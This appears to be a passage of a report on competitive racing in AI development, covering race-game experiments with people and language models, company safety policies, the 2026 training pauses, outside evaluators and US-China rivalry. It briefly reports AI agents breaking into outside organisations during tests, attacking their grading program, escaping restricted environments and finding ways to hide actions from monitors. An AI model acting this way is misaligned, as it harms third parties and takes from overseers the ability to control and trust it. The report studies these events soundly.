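The choices also earned players units worth £2 per 100. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. So in any single round, Unsafe paid more whatever the other player did.

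The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, which made the average length nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × (Unsafe choices ÷ rounds played)

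The maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine faced a 20% risk. Tied players faced the same risk, and losers faced none.

Before racing, players chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, as a measure of their appetite for risk. They also had to pass a test on the rules. During the race they could see both players' last choices, earnings, risk and progress, and had two minutes for each decision.

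The table gives the average earnings, in units, of players who stick to one choice for the whole race, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whether the rival plays Safe or Unsafe. When it is 60% or 90%, the better choice is to match the rival, so these players face a trust dilemma.

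Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that single choice carries a 10% risk. Choosing Unsafe once is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

### What the players did

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected players' appetite for risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. An occasional Unsafe choice was tempting at either level of risk, which may help explain the first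 result.

The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of players in the 60% group. The difference was not significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. Such searches often turn up patterns due to chance, so the findings need a new experiment to confirm them.

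The clearest pattern was that players tended to match their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. People also often copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which makes this finding more believable.

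The effect may be even smaller. When Fernández Domingos and Han let each pair have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the coefficient fell to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

### Whether falling behind made players reckless

The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, as formal models predict for desperate laggards. The evidence for this is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for players' first choices and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that did not.

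The combined estimates show a small opposite effect after a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear effect.

The rules also gave laggards a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every round and earn more without any risk.

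Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would take without one. It also can't prove that a rival's Unsafe choice caused the player's response, because each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the race. Researchers could test both points by having some people play alone and others play against a computer that chose at random.

### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

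In the experiment, a player who always chose Safe could never suffer a setback, whatever the rival did, but a careful AI company can still be harmed by its rivals' mistakes. In Gan's and Tan's models, competitors are less careful when the danger is shared. If people reason this way, they would take more risks in a real AI race than they did in the experiment.

But people may also hold back because they do not want to hurt others. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so concern for other people's safety could not restrain anyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied private risk and that many real failures harm everybody. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would be much closer to the shared risk that matters for transformative AI.

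The stakes were also tiny, since players received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. Someone who gambled freely with a few pounds might be far more careful with a company or a country. Firms and governments also have boards, lawyers and advisers, and they can negotiate, while these players were anonymous and could not make promises. But the players knew more about their rivals than AI companies do, because they could see every choice their rivals made.

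The experiment is modest evidence that people match what their rivals do. If leaders of companies and countries do the same, both recklessness and restraint could spread among them.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same game, each against itself. The table compares the models' choices with those of the people in the original experiment.

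| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models responded to risk very differently, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it followed the payoffs much more closely than people did. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54% over the same range, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every risk level.

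People varied much more than any one model. Some hardly ever chose Unsafe and others nearly always did, while each model mostly kept to a narrow range. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns in the sequences of play. People showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fit one of three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, as about half of its sequences fit none of the patterns.

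This comparison is a little unfair because the human data came from 340 different people, while each model's 60 sequences came from one system playing repeatedly. One person who played 60 times might look just as predictable. The models' narrow range could still matter in practice, because many companies that took advice from the same model might all make the same mistake.

Instructions strongly affected the models' behaviour. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models as having one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked an AI model whether to race might therefore get advice that reflects little more than its own attitude to risk. In people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to behaviour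 in the race.

### Races with more players

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Many formal models predict that danger rises steadily as competitors are added, but neither AI model showed this pattern. This is weak evidence against the formal models, because the payoffs changed with the number of players, and each combination of AI model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

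With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading or tied (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so the leaders are often players who were already taking risks. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the results on position in the human experiment.

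It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17% of the time.

Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. When P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, changing the story but not the rules shifted its choices by up to 34 percentage points, but changing the story made no difference when the letters were swapped. The seven models may be much more capable than this one, but a plausible series of moves does not prove that they were following the race.

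### Arms races and other dilemmas

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,535 short scenarios. They used GPT-5.1 to turn AI risks from a catalogue compiled at MIT into stories with the structure of well-known games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

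Each model played against itself, as in the race study, but made only one choice per scenario. The table shows how often the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in the three games closest to a race.

| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |

The AI models did best in chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way, but both lose most if neither does. This fits the formal models in which rivals become careful if they fear catastrophe enough. Other results are less consistent with careful reasoning about payoffs. A stag hunt should be easier than a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and only 70%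 of stag hunts, and GPT-5.2 did so in 59% and 31%.

The stories seem to account for much of the cooperation. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. A government that gave a model a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one that described the people at risk. The models had nothing to lose, so their answers are better evidence of the advice they might give than of how a government would act.

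Cobben and colleagues then tested six models with prompts that described ways for the two sides to cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best. Across all the games, it raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62%. The mediator was only described in a prompt, and real rivals would first have to find one they both trusted.

In chicken, some of the remedies backfired. Letting the two sides exchange messages raised the share of games in which neither gave way from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models often pressed ahead when they learned the other side would give way. The effect of a believable promise to hold back may therefore depend on which game an AI race resembles, since it gives the rival a reason to hold back too in a trust dilemma but a reason to race in chicken.

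## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

AI companies have far more at stake than the players in the race experiments, who risked a few pounds, and outsiders can see some of what the companies do. If competition erodes safety, the effects should appear in how much companies spend on safety, how long they test new models and whether they keep their promises.

### What outsiders can measure

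There seems to be no reliable public record of how much money, staff or computing power any AI company has devoted to safety over time. Companies occasionally announce figures, but these measure different things. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in outside evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Neither figure shows what share of its resources a company devotes to safety, or whether that share is rising.

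In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligence 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Both of the team's leaders left that month. One, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

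Independent grades are more encouraging. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, asks outside experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. The overall grades for five companies are below.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
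| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The grades rose during a year of fierce competition, which is some evidence against a general collapse in safety. But the institute changed its questions between editions. The graders also rely heavily on published policies and companies' own answers, so a company can raise its grade by writing more down. In both 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme disasters.

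Most reports of shorter testing come from unnamed people. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible, but automation only speeds up the search for dangers somebody has already thought of, and one tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found two months into testing. Nobody outside the companies has a record of how long they tested each model, so any precise percentage for the reduction is a guess.

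The trend has also had exceptions. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* cites his remark, although it is generally scathing about Anthropic.

### What experts expect from racing

Expert opinion is useful here because there is so little data. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

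The experts gave competitive dynamics a severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance that racing would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments took no new measures, and at about 7% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. Few other risk estimates fell by as much. The experts may think racing is easier to fix than most risks, or the drop may be large because the first estimate was high. Saeri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

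"Catastrophe" here is broad enough to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. Racing also causes harm through other risks on the list, so an expert might count the same cyberattack twice. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The study is good evidence that specialists take racing seriously, but not of how much racing has already reduced safety.

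### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that competition has weakened safety comes from the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes which model abilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they would require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

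These conditions have some value, but the clause still lets the least careful company lower the standard for OpenAI. If others adopted similar clauses, one company's carelessness could lower standards across the industry.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a 2023 pledge to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also gave reasons less related to competition, such as the difficulty of telling from tests whether a model is dangerous.

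The new rule resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's reasoning may be right, since Gan found that one careful lab removes only part of the danger. But no company will pause if they all reason this way and the race stays close.

A weaker promise need not mean weaker safeguards, and both companies stopped some of their work in 2026.

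### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. They attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The details come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The table lists the main pauses and delays that followed.

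| Company | What it stopped or delayed | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in August | It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | It released version 6.2 in November |
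| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January, at least | Still on hold in early December |

A model first learns from an enormous amount of text in pretraining, the most expensive stage. Later, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and learns from its successes. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer after disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

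OpenAI paused in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking. Help Net Security reports that the tighter security caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

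Outsiders have only partial evidence that OpenAI restarted safely. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said in October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

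These pauses show that AI companies sometimes stop while their rivals press on, contrary to the simplest view of racing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and OpenAI stayed paused for another nine days. But OpenAI would have had good reasons to stop even without rivals or any concern for the rest of the world, because its agents had attacked another company and might do it again. The pause therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had decided to develop AI more slowly overall.

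GPT-6.1 Astra is a slightly better example of restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved its release because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since customers might have disliked that fault, and the next version came out within two months.

By mid-August, the technology writer M. G. Siegler thought the frontier was "sort of paused". *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler notes that AI companies had no agreement to do the same. They had slowed at about the same time mainly because they had similar accidents, and any of them could speed up again before the others.

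### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a more deliberate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always tried to be careful and succeed commercially, but that this was no longer enough. Companies would also have to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that agents somewhat more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He thought that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

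He wanted every frontier lab to admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because competition law might otherwise forbid such an agreement. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its supply of chips.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, and had already proposed an industry body to test frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models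 over safety.

These men gave up very little by agreeing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman made one concrete promise, about evaluators, and Musk made none.

Fudenberg and Koh describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on tools for controlling how fast the most advanced AI improves. This request was more modest than the 2023 letter's call for an immediate pause, but perhaps more useful, because nobody yet knows how to enforce a limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei took Cold War arms control as his model. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions.

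### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised four layers of checks, including internal controls, oversight by a board committee and outside audits. The accord has no penalties and no speed limit, so Gan finds that it would not slow a race.

Signing the accord still had some effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they admitted evaluators that autumn, and a company that has publicly promised audits will find it embarrassing to refuse them. But this pressure is strongest on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those may not be the companies that most need auditing.

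### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic was the first AI company to admit outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR's staff access like that of its own employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the arrangement covers six people, who have company computers and office space. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined secrets, and METR can object publicly when it does. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish.

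OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will look at different problems. Apollo, for instance, will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful protection, but an employee who wanted to warn the public would need more.

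*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a helpful kind of competition, which it calls a race to the top. When someone turns down a rival to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the rival why, and he says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise fits this account, but OpenAI delivered a weaker version two months later, which suggests that competition for a good reputation improves companies' announcements more than the details that outsiders rarely read.

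The funding of evaluations is also a problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also choose their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

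### Whether anybody slowed down

On 5 November, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was developing AI, based on a review that began before the new arrangement. The pace was about twice that of a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

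Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said a full account would be commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, and the second is a problem for openness, since explaining why AI is speeding up could speed it up more.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

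On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees to safety-related work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. These figures do not show what share of its staff or effort now goes to safety.

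*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair as a measure of what Anthropic gave up, but six weeks looks smaller as a measure of the time the world gained. If AI now improves twice as fast as before, a year brings 104 weeks of progress at the old pace, and a complete six-week stop would reduce that to 92. Anthropic's delay was not a complete stop, since smaller-scale research continued.

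Anthropic also says it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Nobody outside Anthropic can check either of its voluntary steps. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Evaluators with enough access could solve this problem if Anthropic let them publish the dates.

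Rivals do not seem to have slowed. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November, and that Google released Gemini Neon, which was well received. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Releases are an imperfect guide because they depend on training that began months earlier, so any slowdown in autumn 2026 might not show until 2027.

OpenAI has suggested a better measure by publishing figures for how its models' perplexity has changed over time and inviting other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Regular figures from every lab would at least show which labs' pretraining progress was speeding up, though they would miss much of what models learn in later stages.

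OpenAI also issued a statement on the day of Amodei's second essay. The company proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved, and said its September pause had significantly hurt its competitive position. It does not appear to have slowed down in response to Anthropic's delay. The two companies publicly agree that they should go more slowly, but so far each has paused on its own schedule.

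### Accidents, lawsuits and investors

Accidents and lawsuits also put pressure on these companies, so competition doesn't explain every lapse, and a pause doesn't always mean that a company resisted competition. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. Its agreements with evaluators came in the same week that California sued it, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI had promised two months earlier to bring in evaluators, but a company facing such a lawsuit has an obvious reason to let inspectors in.

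More lawsuits may follow, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such lawsuits are the kind of liability that Tan recommended.

Anthropic's delay is harder to dismiss because it did not follow an accident. But its timing was convenient. The company had gone public on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Better security for a model's weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company might have paid for it anyway.

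On the other hand, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on 26 October. Tech Trenches found it in the company's prospectus, listed among the risks to the business alongside a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic compared with its rivals. False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the delay was very probably real. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may have contributed to the rise, but investors clearly did not panic. If shareholders tolerate short delays, caution may hurt a company less than it does in most of the formal models.

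### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics attribute Amodei's proposals to commercial self-interest. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports their fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in 1971, writing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

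The objection is weakest against voluntary delays. If the leader stops alone, its rivals catch up, so the delay weakens its position rather than protecting it. Anthropic lost time to OpenAI and Google when it held back Mythos, and may lose more with its next model.

By contrast, a rule that limited all companies to the same rate of improvement would keep today's leader in front for as long as the rule lasted. Audits would also burden small companies more, because they cost about the same for a company of any size. Anthropic can plan to spend $1 billion on building up evaluation, which would bankrupt most of its potential competitors. A law could reduce this burden by covering only companies that train the largest models and by paying for evaluators from a common fund. It could not remove the burden entirely, because a small company that succeeded would eventually train models large enough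 to be covered.

Some protection for incumbents might make the race safer, because in several of the formal models, fewer competitors mean less danger. But it would also leave a handful of people in control of a very powerful technology, and the experts in the Delphi study rated concentration of power almost as severe a risk as racing.

Others criticise Amodei for asking too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also argues for staying ahead because he thinks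 a leading company can do the most to pull others towards safety. This argument is awkward because any company that accepts it can always find a safety reason to keep racing.

Karpf concedes that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still thinks the industry should not regulate itself, so judging Amodei's motives can't settle the argument. Amodei now seems to agree with Karpf at least partly. According to UA.News, he says voluntary steps are insufficient and only a law can make every company comply.

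## How rivalry between states has shaped AI rules, access and military use

Any law that slowed American AI companies would have to overcome the objection that it would help China. People who raise this objection usually assume that the two countries are racing each other for the same thing.

### The American case for a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme would give the leading AI companies long-term government contracts and would have the same priority for supplies as urgent military projects.

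The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It lists more than 90 measures, many of them concerning power stations, data centres, exports and deregulation. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Countries in this race compete for customers as much as for inventions, and a country could lead in one while trailing in the other.

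Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is already winning. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In January, Epoch AI had estimated the lead at about seven months. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*).

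The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. American officials who talk about a race for super intelligence may therefore mean ordinary chatbots and chips.

All these statements show that the American government thinks it is in a race. They are not evidence of what China is doing.

### What China appears to want

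Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a desperate race.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China could still badly want much better AI without being in that race.

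Some of the people who promote the story of an AI race gain from it. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare them to past interest groups that had inside information and exaggerated foreign threats. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has used the same rivalry to argue for selling chips to China, on the grounds that this would make Chinese developers depend on American hardware. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, which may still be true.

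Former officials and scholars gave the Los Angeles Times conflicting views in May 2026. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy, said the Chinese see several races and care most about getting AI into factories, robots and household devices. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans. A Chinese government plan from August 2025 fits this description. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but none for AGI.

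Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, was unconvinced. He thought China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen another path, and he pointed out that heads of Chinese labs complain about the shortage. Some of them want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company would aim beyond it for superintelligence. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own on the American models' answers, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving this.

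It is hard to tell from outside whether China is unwilling to race for advanced AI or unable to. One clue is that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington lets them buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, attributes this to China's efforts to develop its own chips. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would decide the contest between states, would probably want every chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers, which makes sense in a contest that lasts decades.

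Rendall and colleagues therefore seem to be right about Chinese policy so far. Chinese companies may be in more of a hurry than their government, since they have rented a lot of computing power abroad. It is unclear what the government would do if it had enough chips or came to believe that an American company was close to superintelligence.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival's weapons programme before. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to a new kind of bomb. Fear that Germany would build one first drove the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. But by mid-1942 Germany had decided against a crash programme because its experts doubted a bomb would be ready in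 time to affect the war. It spent roughly a thousandth as much as the Americans and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were in developing an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project only because he feared a German bomb, left soon afterwards. He is the only scientist known to have quit for reasons of conscience. The others carried on, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

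The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had some of the world's best physicists and outsiders could not see what they were doing. By late 1944, the Allies had evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb, but this made little difference to the Manhattan Project because it had other purposes by then, including ending the war with Japan. This is a worrying precedent for AI.

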